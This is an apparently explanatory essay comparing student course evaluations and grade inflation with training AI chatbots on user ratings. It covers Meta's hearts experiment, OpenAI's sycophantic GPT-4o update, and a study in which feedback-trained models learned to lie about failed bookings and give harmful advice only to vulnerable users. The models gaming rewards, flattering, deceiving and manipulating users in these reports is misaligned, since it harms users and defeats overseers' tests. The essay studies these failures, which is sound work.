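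Washington's formula has a similar weakness because it relies on the grade students expect when they fill in the form. An instructor could hint at harsh marking, collect the forms and then grade generously. With ratings unchanged, lowering the expected relative grade from 5 to 4 adds 0.34 points to the adjusted median. The instructor gains only if worried students lower their ratings by less than 0.34 points, which is likely if part of the link between grades and ratings comes from good teaching.

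A developer can protect itself by repeating its experiments on length, tone and agreement after every round of training. It should also check the new version against an outcome not used in the correction, such as hidden tests for code. If the corrected reward keeps rising while that outcome stays flat, the model is probably gaining reward through an influence that the correction misses.

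## What happens when high ratings are rewarded

If nobody gains from a high rating, sources of bias such as lenient grading stay at roughly their usual level, and a university that knows about them can allow for them. This changes once high ratings lead to promotion or are used to train a model. An instructor can raise ratings by redesigning a course, which takes months and may not work, or by marking more generously, which takes no extra time. Ratings can therefore become more biased once someone has a reason to raise them, and a validity test done before the rewards began may no longer apply.

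### Grade inflation

American colleges have raised their grades for decades, even though their students study less. The average grade rose from 2.93 in 1991–92 to 3.11 in 2006–07, on a scale where an A is worth 4. A's grew from about 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% by 2006. The time that full-time students spent on classes and study fell from 40 hours a week in 1961 to 27 in 2003. In *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, Stroebe (2016) argues that course evaluations are a major cause of both trends.

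He argues that students give better ratings for good grades and light work, and that universities base pay, promotion and tenure on those ratings, so instructors have a reason to grade generously and assign less work. Some do this deliberately, but others may do it without noticing. Suppose an instructor with poor ratings hears that the hardest topics need more time, and drops a few other topics to make room. Grades and ratings go up, so the instructor keeps the change, and the course has become easier without anyone intending it. AI training resembles this unintentional case, because the model generates many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

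In his 2020 article, Stroebe adds that the incentive is stronger where a university sets a high standard of comparison, such as the department's average or its 70th percentile. Such standards could also lead instructors to keep marking more generously. If they all do so, all the ratings rise but nobody moves up the ranking, so anyone who wants to stand out has to be more generous still.

Some instructors admit to making their courses easier. In a 1980 survey at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, 22% of respondents said the introduction of evaluations had led them to cover less material, and 38% said they had made their courses less difficult. In a later survey at California State University, Fullerton, 72% believed evaluations encouraged colleagues to water down their courses. Both surveys were small, and people with strong opinions about evaluations may have been more likely to answer.

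The timing fits the argument less well. Grades were already rising slowly in the 1930s and 1940s. They rose steeply in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s and rose again from the 1980s by 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade. The steepest rise came before most colleges used student ratings, which Seldin's surveys place after 1973. Grades were then flat for much of the decade in which the use of ratings more than doubled. Stroebe emphasises the 1980s, when ratings became a standard part of personnel decisions, but the share of As rose by 28 percentage points between 1960 and 2006, and 16 of those points had come by 1988.

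Other causes could explain much of the rise. Many people attribute the increase in the 1960s to professors who wanted to protect weak students from the Vietnam War draft. Stuart Rojstaczer, who compiled the national figures, attributes the later increase partly to compulsory evaluations, but also to students' growing focus on careers and to tuition that rose faster than family incomes. Students who pay a lot may expect a good grade in return.

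Lenient grading also attracts students, which gives instructors and departments a reason to grade leniently even if nobody reads the evaluations. Stroebe cites a study in which students not majoring in economics were 18% less likely to take a second economics course if they got a B instead of an A in the first. In 1998, Cornell University decided to publish the median grade for every course, hoping to encourage students to take courses with lower grades. Instead, the proportion of students in courses with a median of A rose by 42%, while the proportion of such courses rose by only 16%.

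Grades have risen much less in physics, chemistry and mathematics, even though students evaluate their instructors there too. Stroebe suggests that instructors in these fields agree more on what a course must cover, which leaves them less freedom to make it easier. If he is right, the effect of rewarding ratings depends heavily on how much freedom the rated party has to raise them without doing better work.

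### Instructors with more or less at stake

Comparing instructors who need good ratings with colleagues who don't avoids many of the problems of comparing decades. At one medium-sized state university, untenured staff gave grades half a point higher on average than tenured staff, according to a 1998 study by Moore and Trahan that Stroebe cites. But the two groups may have taught different courses, or begun their careers when grading habits were different.

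Keng (2018), in *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency, teaching effectiveness and student effort*, studied a change in tenure policy at a public university in Taiwan. Assistant professors appointed before autumn 2005 had no deadline for getting tenure, and their contracts were renewed automatically every two years. Those appointed later came under a new system that used student evaluations as a measure of teaching. The new system reduced students' chance of failing a class by 15%. It also lowered the professors' value added in students' later courses by 0.32 standard deviations of the average grades in those courses.

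This is the best evidence for Stroebe's argument, because it shows both more lenient grading and less lasting learning under pressure. But a tenure system usually also pressures professors to publish, which may lead them to spend less time on teaching and to mark generously to avoid arguments with students. Because the whole system changed, this evidence can't isolate the effect of evaluations.

In *Why Do We Inflate Grades?*, Chen, Hansen and Lowe (2021) studied a university that made some of its temporary part-time instructors permanent full-time lecturers. Temporary instructors gave higher grades, but students learned about as much from both groups and rated them about equally effective. If lenient grading raises ratings, the temporary instructors should have been rated higher, unless their lenient grading made up for some disadvantage, such as having less time for students.

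The pressure may also affect some instructors more than others. Wake Forest University's *New study looks at gender, teaching contracts and grade inflation* describes research by Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero, who found that women on temporary or tenure-track contracts gave higher grades than tenured women. The grades men gave differed little between ranks. The research also found some evidence that women who gave higher grades were more likely to keep their jobs. One possible explanation is that strict marking lowers women's ratings more than men's.

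According to The College Fix, Gourley and Madonia found a small but statistically significant drop in the same professors' ratings from just before to just after they got tenure. At the University of California, San Diego, however, the ratings of 120 assistant professors did not change significantly after tenure. De Leon (2024), in *Does Tenure Influence Teaching Performance?*, also found no significant change at one unit of a Philippine state university.

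Even a clear drop in ratings after tenure would be hard to interpret. Professors might have stopped grading generously, or they might be putting less effort into teaching. Gourley and Madonia favour the second explanation for at least some professors, and students reported that professors were less available after tenure. Rewarding ratings may therefore increase real effort as well as leniency. To tell which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how much students learned from the same professor before and after tenure.

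These studies suggest that instructors with insecure jobs often mark more generously. They don't show that evaluations caused most of the national rise in grades, and some of that rise clearly began without evaluations.

### Choosing the best-rated candidates

Rewarding ratings can change outcomes even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a department simply hires the applicants with the best ratings. If the correlation between ratings and the target outcome is ρ, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, a candidate whose rating is k standard deviations above average has

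expected outcome = ρ × k

also in standard deviations from the average. For the best-rated of 16 candidates, k is about 1.77. At the Air Force Academy, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with professors' value added in calculus and −0.31 with their value added in later courses. The table shows what picking the best-rated candidate would do at those correlations, in standard deviations of teacher quality.

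| Number of candidates | k | Current course | Later courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.37 | −0.32 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.64 | −0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.90 | −0.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +1.17 | −1.00 |

A department that judged its hiring by results in the current course would think it was doing well. The effects would be small, because a professor one standard deviation better than average changed scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Hiring the best-rated of 16 professors would raise calculus scores by about 0.03 standard deviations and lower later scores by about as much. The loss is less certain than the gain, because the negative correlation behind it is less well established.

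Each additional candidate soon adds little benefit or harm. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles k, and a university can only choose among people who exist.

Training an AI model doesn't have this limit. In Meta's experiment, the assistant wrote four replies at a time, so choosing the best one gave a k of only about 1.03. But each update made similar replies more likely, so later choices started from a higher average. After thousands of updates, the assistant can write replies the old version would almost never have written. The penalty for drifting from the old version slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

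### How optimisation changes the correlation

The formula assumes that ρ stays the same, but rewarding ratings can change it. In this invented example, an instructor's rating is the sum of teaching quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent bonus for leniency, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ratings then correlate with teaching quality at 0.89. The university now starts to reward high ratings, and instructors could respond in several ways:

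| Response | New correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone becomes more lenient by the same amount | 0.89 |
| Some become much more lenient and others refuse, so the bonus has a standard deviation of 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Weaker teachers become more lenient to make up for 80% of their disadvantage | 0.37 |

In the first case, grades rise but the ratings still rank instructors as well as before. In the third, the instructors with the most to gain from leniency are the most lenient, which hides the differences that the university wants to see. If their leniency more than made up for their disadvantage, the correlation would turn negative.

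Selection also weakens the correlation among the people who remain. If ρ is 0.5 among all applicants and the department considers only the best-rated 10%, the correlation within that group is about 0.23, because their ratings vary less.

Multisection studies of course evaluations found a much weaker correlation between ratings and learning from 1981 onwards than before. Universities were making more use of ratings in personnel decisions during those years, so instructors may have learned to raise their ratings in ways that didn't help students. But small studies with extreme results were more common in the earlier period, which could explain the drop just as well.

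AI experiments can show the change more directly, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. In one of the reading tests by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model had trained to win approval. If half the answers are correct and evaluators approve half of them, the correlation between approval and correctness is

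ρ = 1 − 2 × error rate

On that simplifying assumption, the correlation fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. Evaluators had slightly favored correct answers before training, and training led them to slightly favor incorrect ones.

A stronger correlation doesn't guarantee safety either. The evaluators' judgements of programs correlated at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, slightly higher than the 0.43 Cohen found for course evaluations. Even so, training the model made evaluators much more likely to accept incorrect programs. Readers in the other experiments also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after training, so asking how sure they were would not have solved the problem.

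Wen and colleagues then tried to detect misleading replies from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. It did no better than chance on the models whose training had unintentionally taught them to mislead people.

Models used as judges can become less reliable in the same way. In the 2026 rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit as medical training continued.

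### Training for hearts at Meta

In an experiment, Meta trained its chatbot on real users' ratings and tested the result on real users. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table compares the two versions trained with weight on hearts to the one trained without it.

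| | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval | +0.7% to +19% | +19% to +37% |
| Change in helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" (0.72% with no weight) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. Still, the larger increase is well beyond what chance would produce.

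Helpfulness fell, although Han and colleagues say it was generally positively correlated with hearts. By the selection formula, training for more hearts should therefore have made the assistant more helpful. One explanation is that the correlation weakened as the replies changed. Another, which Han and colleagues give, is that a training run can only achieve so much, so training for hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness. In that case, helpfulness would have fallen even if hearts had been a harmless goal. The helpfulness figures also come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so they don't directly measure how much help users got.

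Helpfulness fell further as the weight increased. It fell 4% with the first 9.7% increase in hearts, and another 12 points with the next 18-point increase. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions.

The assistant had learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message, probably because users often leave hearts when they end a conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeated its goodbye when the user wrote something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

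These farewells can't account for most of the extra hearts. If messages with "bye" still drew hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, but hearts rose 28%. Han and colleagues also noticed more exclamation marks and a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have enjoyed these conversations more, which is a real benefit. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

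The earlier correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts doesn't rule out such problems, because it came from ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. After the assistant was trained on the predictions, hearts still rose as predicted, but so did the number of pointless farewells. A developer using predicted hearts to decide which version to release would have favored the one with the most obvious fault.

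### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found a similar problem only after releasing a GPT-4o update to everyone. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

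The combined model also did well in most tests before release. Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences between two replies, and how much people use the model. None of these would necessarily reveal sycophancy, since users often like sycophantic replies. Thumbs ratings were a particularly weak check because the model had been trained on the same kind of signal.

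Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results from users and decided to release the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

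The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI says that, besides flattering people, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

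OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes that it believed had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. Memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

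Thumbs ratings plausibly contributed to the sycophancy. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies higher, and Meta's results show how a new signal can draw training away from existing goals. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for models trained without each change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether thumbs ratings caused most of the sycophancy, or whether the same signal would have been harmless alongside a stronger main reward. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

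A developer could check whether changes that seem harmless separately become harmful together by training a version with each combination of the changes and testing every version for sycophancy. Three changes, each either included or left out, give eight versions.

### Learning which users to mislead

Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs were each one signal among several. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when models are trained mainly to get good user feedback. They used simulated users because exposing real people to some of the models' advice would be unethical.

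The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users played by a second language model. The researchers labelled the conversations with the best ratings as thumbs-up and those with the worst as thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations across four kinds of use.

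| Use | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

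The model had rarely behaved like this before this training, except to some extent when giving advice and answering political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In the emotional support setting, most real people would probably not reward a model for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit, for instance by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest gave good ratings for sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them.

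Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If harmful advice appeared in 2% of conversations, a developer who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were easy to exploit, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training data into every round, but even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour decreased only a little. The safety training did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have believed that the problem was solved. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped, but not always. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned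 to discourage users from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as being good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its reply, but a developer who relied on it to find bad intentions would often have read that the advice was meant to help.

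The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They also admit that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic. The models were small and are now old, although several Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The booking result is the easiest to apply to real products, because even a user who isn't gullible may be pleased to hear that a booking went through if they can't see that it failed.

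### Why teachers adapt less than models

Teachers get few chances to learn what raises their ratings. A lecturer who teaches four courses a year for six years before a tenure decision receives 24 sets of results, each mixing the effects of many choices. Meta's training run, by contrast, took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. Even a small advantage, such as the one for saying goodbye, can influence training when there are that many examples.

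Teachers also see only the average rating and anonymous comments, so they can't easily tell which treatment each student would reward. They could hardly give generous grades only to the students who would reward them without anyone noticing. Feedback training, by contrast, links each rating to the conversation that produced it, including anything users revealed about themselves. This allowed the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment to treat the vulnerable 2% differently.

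Professional norms restrain teachers too. In the Wisconsin survey, 62% of respondents did not report making their courses less difficult, although some may have been unwilling to admit it. An AI model's closest equivalent is its earlier training, but training the model to earn high ratings can overwrite it. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment began with safety training, but much of the effect of that training was lost in a few rounds.

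Grade inflation is also easier to notice than sycophancy, because universities record every grade and anyone with access to the records can plot the average. There is no automatic record of how often an assistant agrees with users who are wrong. OpenAI was not measuring this before release, so it had to notice the problem in other ways.

Developers can reverse a mistake much more easily than colleges can. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept a copy. Wellesley dropped its cap on grades in 2019, and Princeton had dropped a similar policy in 2014. Stroebe suspects that both colleges worried about their graduates competing for jobs with people from universities that graded more generously. A developer could still face the same kind of competition if users left a less agreeable assistant for a rival that flattered them.

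## Deciding how much weight user ratings should carry

Whether ratings are accurate enough depends on what a university or developer does with them. A complaint on a course evaluation form can help an instructor rewrite a confusing assignment, even if the form is a poor guide to who deserves tenure. A developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find improvements, notice failures, train a model or decide whether to release it, and each use needs a different kind of validity.

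### Four uses of the same ratings

Feedback used for improvement doesn't have to be as accurate as feedback used for other purposes. The person reading it can check each complaint and ignore the ones that make no sense, so a mistaken complaint wastes a few minutes. But the feedback has to be specific, because an instructor or an engineer can't tell from a low average what to change.

Thumbs-downs can serve as an alarm even if they correlate only weakly with mistakes, because an alarm only has to go off more often when something has failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of an assistant's replies contain a serious mistake, and that users give a thumbs-down to 2% of those replies and 0.2% of the rest. A million replies would then bring 1,000 thumbs-downs for replies with serious mistakes and 1,900 for the others. Reviewers who read those 2,900 replies would find a serious mistake in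 34% of them, about seven times the rate in a random sample, even though the correlation between mistakes and thumbs-downs across the million replies is only 0.07. But 98% of the replies with serious mistakes would get no thumbs-down, so a week with few complaints is weak evidence that all is well.

A term in a training reward has to meet a much higher standard. Nobody checks each rating before it changes the model, and training favours whatever raises the score, as it did with the goodbyes at Meta. The ratings therefore have to keep tracking the target outcome after the model has adapted to them. They also have to add information that the reward's other signals lack.

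Ratings used to decide whether to release a model have to rank its versions correctly. They can fail to do this even when users prefer correct replies within each version. The ratings should also be independent of training. Otherwise, a model that has learned to win undeserved ratings will pass the test and be released to every user.

### What universities decided

Universities have argued most about using ratings to judge instructors, the use closest to a release test for a model. The best-known ruling concerned Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, where the faculty association and the administration had disagreed about the evaluation forms since 2003. The association filed grievances in 2009 and 2015, according to the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). The university argued that the forms provided relevant information despite their problems.

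In June 2018 an arbitrator, William Kaplan, ruled that Toronto Metropolitan University could not use student evaluation results to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. The university's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists his orders. The university had to replace the numerical scale with letters and drop the question about overall effectiveness. It had to report the response rate and how many students gave each answer, and teach the people who evaluate faculty about biases in the forms. For probationary faculty, it had to stop using the online form in courses taught in person, unless the two sides agreed on a substitute.

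Kaplan did not ban the forms. He still valued them as the main source of information about students' experience, according to *Significant arbitration decision on use of student questionnaires for teaching evaluation*, a summary by Ontario's confederation of faculty associations (OCUFA). He objected to treating that experience as a measure of teaching, and found that averages "establish nothing relevant or useful about teaching effectiveness". That finding is stronger than the research supports, since ratings at the Air Force Academy did track learning in the rated course to some extent. The expert evidence he accepted came from two reports that OCUFA had commissioned to support the faculty's case, one of them by Philip Stark, a co-author of the French study of gender bias.

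*Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (Farr, 2018) reports that Kaplan thought detailed teaching dossiers and peer evaluation gave the most accurate picture of an instructor. Jim Clark, a reader of the article, asked for evidence that colleagues' visits or instructors' own dossiers are more valid than ratings. The question is fair because two colleagues who watch the same instructor often disagree.

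The collective agreement that the university and the association signed included the rule on promotion and tenure, but they were still negotiating several of the other orders at the time. The university still surveys students, and by 2026 it had renamed the form the *Course Operations Survey*. The ruling has had some influence elsewhere. Lorinc reports that the University of Lethbridge gives a copy to new members of its hiring and tenure committees.

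The American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019), endorsed by 24 other scholarly societies, takes a similar position. It recommends asking students about their experiences, and using the answers only alongside teaching materials, colleagues' observations and instructors' own reflections. It advises universities not to compare instructors with one another or with a department average, but accepts comparing an instructor's ratings over time. Comparing over time removes influences that stay the same, such as the instructor's gender, but a rise in ratings could still come from more generous grading. Developers can't avoid comparing models, because releasing a new version means preferring it to the old one.

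The University of Oregon replaced its course evaluation form in autumn 2019. An earlier study there had found that female instructors received lower ratings although their students did better in later courses. The university's *About the Student Experience Survey* describes the new form. Students mark ten elements of a course, such as its organisation, as beneficial, neutral or in need of improvement, then write about the element that helped them most and the one that most needs to change. The university doesn't calculate average scores. It runs one survey midway through the term, which only the instructor sees, and another at the end, which evaluators also see. Instructors can therefore ask for criticism while there is still time to act on it, without having it added to their file.

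The University of Oregon Senate's *Student Experience Survey Response Rate Report* (2021) compares two years of the old form with the first two years of the new one.

| | Old form | New survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average response rate | 59.4% | 24.2% |
| Students who commented, per course | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Comments that instructors saw, per course | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| Comments that evaluators saw, per course | 8.4 | 21.1 |
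| Words that instructors saw, per course | 613 | 413 |

Evaluators saw more comments mainly because the old system had shown them only the signed ones, and because the new survey requires students to write something. The fall in responses probably had little to do with the questions, since pilots of the new survey had drawn more responses than the old form. Around the same time, the pandemic began, the university cut the response period from about 12 days to 5, and the midway survey doubled the number of forms. The university also stopped withholding grades from students who hadn't responded.

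In pilots with the same instructors teaching the same courses, personal remarks fell from 21% of comments to 1.5%, according to SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025). But none of these results show whether Oregon now identifies good teaching more accurately. Testing that against students' later grades would be harder than before, because the new survey produces no scores to correlate with them. The university also uses peer reviews as evidence, which some faculty dismissed as "love letters". It has since introduced a review template with prompts for specific examples.

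Other universities have also given student evaluations less weight, but not always as much less as they first intended. The University of Southern California's provost banned student evaluations as a primary measure in promotion decisions, then revised the policy after hearing from faculty. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How* (2019) reports that the university settled on a process based largely on peer review, with student evaluations helping to measure engagement.

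### When fair ratings misjudge people

Most of these reforms respond to evidence that ratings are biased or only weakly related to learning. In *Unbiased, reliable, and valid student evaluations can still be unfair*, Esarey and Valdes (2020) simulated what would happen if defenders of ratings were right. They gave each of a million simulated instructors a percentile rank for teaching quality and another for ratings, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two, about the highest that research supports. They also assumed that an instructor's average rating never varied by chance and that ratings were not biased against any group. The two ranks could then differ only because of individual traits, such as personality, that are unrelated to teaching quality.

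When they compared two instructors at random, the one with the higher rating was the worse teacher almost 37% of the time. Tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. If ratings and quality jointly follow a normal distribution, a short formula gives the same result:

share of pairs ranked wrongly = arccos(ρ) / π

Here ρ is the correlation and arccos gives an angle in radians. The share of pairs in the wrong order is 43.6% when ρ is 0.2, 36.9% when it is 0.4, and still 14.4% when it is 0.9.

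In the simulation, a committee could make fewer errors by ignoring small differences in ratings, but it could then seldom reach a decision. The error rate fell to 10% only when two instructors' ratings were at least 39 percentile points apart, and to 5% at about 54 points. Only about 21% of pairs were at least 54 points apart. Extreme ratings were also unreliable. Of the instructors in the bottom fifth for ratings, 27% taught better than the median instructor. Of those in the top 5%, more than 18% were no better than the median.

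These figures depend on how teaching quality is distributed. Esarey and Valdes also simulated a university where a small group of instructors taught badly and received poor ratings, while the rest varied widely in quality. The correlation was still about 0.4, but less than 1% of the instructors in the bottom tenth for ratings were better than the median, compared with 21% under a normal distribution. Low ratings would be a good way to find bad teachers there. But a committee can't tell whether its own university is like this without measuring teaching quality in some other way.

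They therefore suggest using low ratings as an easy way to choose instructors for a fuller evaluation, and also evaluating a random sample of instructors with good ratings, since some of them will be poor teachers. A developer could do the same by having experts read replies with a thumbs-down and a random sample of those with a thumbs-up.

Random errors matter less when training a model than when deciding whether to promote a teacher. A reward that picks the better of two replies only 63% of the time can still improve a model, because independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Errors with a common cause, such as a taste for flattery, don't cancel out. In promotion, a teacher who unfairly loses a job gains nothing when a colleague is lucky. Deciding whether to release a model is more like promotion, because it is a single decision and one error can make it wrong.

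### Combining thumbs ratings with an expert score

Esarey and Valdes also recommend averaging several measures of teaching, which works best if the measures have different faults. If four measures each correlate at 0.4 with teaching quality and at 0.2 with one another, their average correlates at 0.63 with quality. If they correlate at 0.8 with one another, the average correlates at only 0.43 with quality, because the measures mostly share the same errors.

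A plain average makes sense only if the measures are about equally good. Suppose instead that an expert's score for a reply correlates at 0.6 with the target outcome, and thumbs ratings correlate at 0.2. Rescale both so that they have a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The weights that best predict the outcome are

expert weight = (0.6 − 0.2 r) / (1 − r²)

thumbs weight = (0.2 − 0.6 r) / (1 − r²)

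| Correlation between expert score and thumbs (r) | Expert weight | Thumbs weight | Correlation of the combined score with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

Thumbs ratings have the same positive correlation with the outcome in every row, but their best weight ranges from one third to slightly below zero. The best weight is zero when r is one third.

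To see why, suppose that in the last row thumbs ratings added no information about the outcome beyond the expert score. They would still correlate with the outcome at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because they overlap with the expert score. Their actual correlation is only 0.20, so among replies with the same expert score, the ones that users like more are slightly worse on average. This could happen if experts and users both enjoy polished writing. A popular reply is then more likely to owe part of its expert score to polish, and the negative weight partly corrects for this.

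However, a developer shouldn't put a weight of −0.05 into a reward, because it would barely improve predictions and training would push the model towards replies that users dislike. The right weight is also hard to estimate. If a developer compared 20 versions and found an r of 0.25, the 95% interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.62, which covers every row of the table.

Even where the best weight is positive, the benefit can be small. With an r of 0.1, adding thumbs ratings raises the correlation with the outcome from 0.60 to 0.62. The developer has to weigh this gain against the risk that training will exploit whatever users wrongly reward, which would also make the original correlations out of date. For factual or medical questions, where experts can judge replies well, leaving thumbs ratings out of the reward is a sensible default. Thumbs ratings deserve far more weight for jokes or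 bedtime stories, because the user's enjoyment is most of the target outcome.

### Promises after the GPT-4o update

OpenAI announced changes to its release process in May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company had used tests for problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It said it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would add tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release because of testers' impressions even if the model did well in live trials with users, so good ratings alone would no longer be enough.

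In its first post on the problem, OpenAI also said it planned to change the feedback it trains on to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with replies that please people only briefly. But satisfaction weeks later is still the user's opinion. In the British trial of GPT-4o, people who had followed its advice valued it highly, although they were no better off than the control group.

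Another plan was to let users choose between several default personalities. This could make ratings easier to interpret, because people who want a warmer assistant could select one instead of giving ratings that make everyone's assistant warmer. OpenAI also proposed an early testing phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but they are unlikely to be typical.

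OpenAI published these promises within days of the withdrawal, before it could have had results. Evidence that the promised changes worked would include sycophancy scores for successive versions, on questions kept out of training, and examples of launches that testers stopped even though users had liked the model. OpenAI also did not explain in the posts whether heavier use in live trials would still count in a model's favour, even though people in the experiments on personal advice were more willing to return to a sycophantic model.

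### The case for keeping user ratings

Developers still have reason to listen to users. According to *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience (SPLE)*, which argues for presenting course evaluations as reports of students' experience, students "occupy a position in the classroom that no other observer shares". Only they can report whether they felt able to take part or could see how the course fitted together. Similarly, users know what they were trying to do and whether the reply helped.

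User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised bad behaviour in the GPT-4o update that its standard tests had missed. Feedback can therefore help detect problems even if it does harm as part of the reward.

Users also ask for things that developers don't expect. OpenAI said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Experts can write excellent tests for the conversations they expect and still overlook a common use.

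ChatGPT's users live in many countries and circumstances that its designers have never experienced. A reviewer in San Francisco may approve rental advice that makes no sense in Lagos. If the developer ignores users' ratings, the tastes of its own staff and paid experts will count for more. Few users leave thumbs ratings, though, so ratings from a random sample would represent users better.

Developers often replace human raters with other AI models, which can share biases of their own. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) tested 16 language models on transcripts of American mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. The models rated aspects of teaching such as how well the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with students' mistakes. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons from video, and the researchers had estimates of how much each teacher's students learned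 over the year.

The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the observers. Those that matched the observers better were no better at identifying the teachers whose students learned more, and their ratings often correlated negatively with learning. Choosing a different model or prompt didn't reliably help, and in the pairs that Hardy and Kim compared, models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than those that didn't.

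Using a panel of models may not fix this. Hardy and Kim tried counting only the cases where three models all agreed, and separately tried giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge. Both methods often worsened the match with students' learning. The models had probably learned similar ideas about good teaching from similar text, so their agreement mostly showed that they had the same bias.

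The models read only part of a transcript, while the observers watched the lesson, and one lesson is a small sample of a year's teaching. These limitations would tend to pull the correlations towards zero, but wouldn't normally make them negative. Some of the models were also old, and current ones may judge lessons better. A developer that wants to replace users with a panel of models should therefore test the panel against measured outcomes first, as it would test thumbs ratings.
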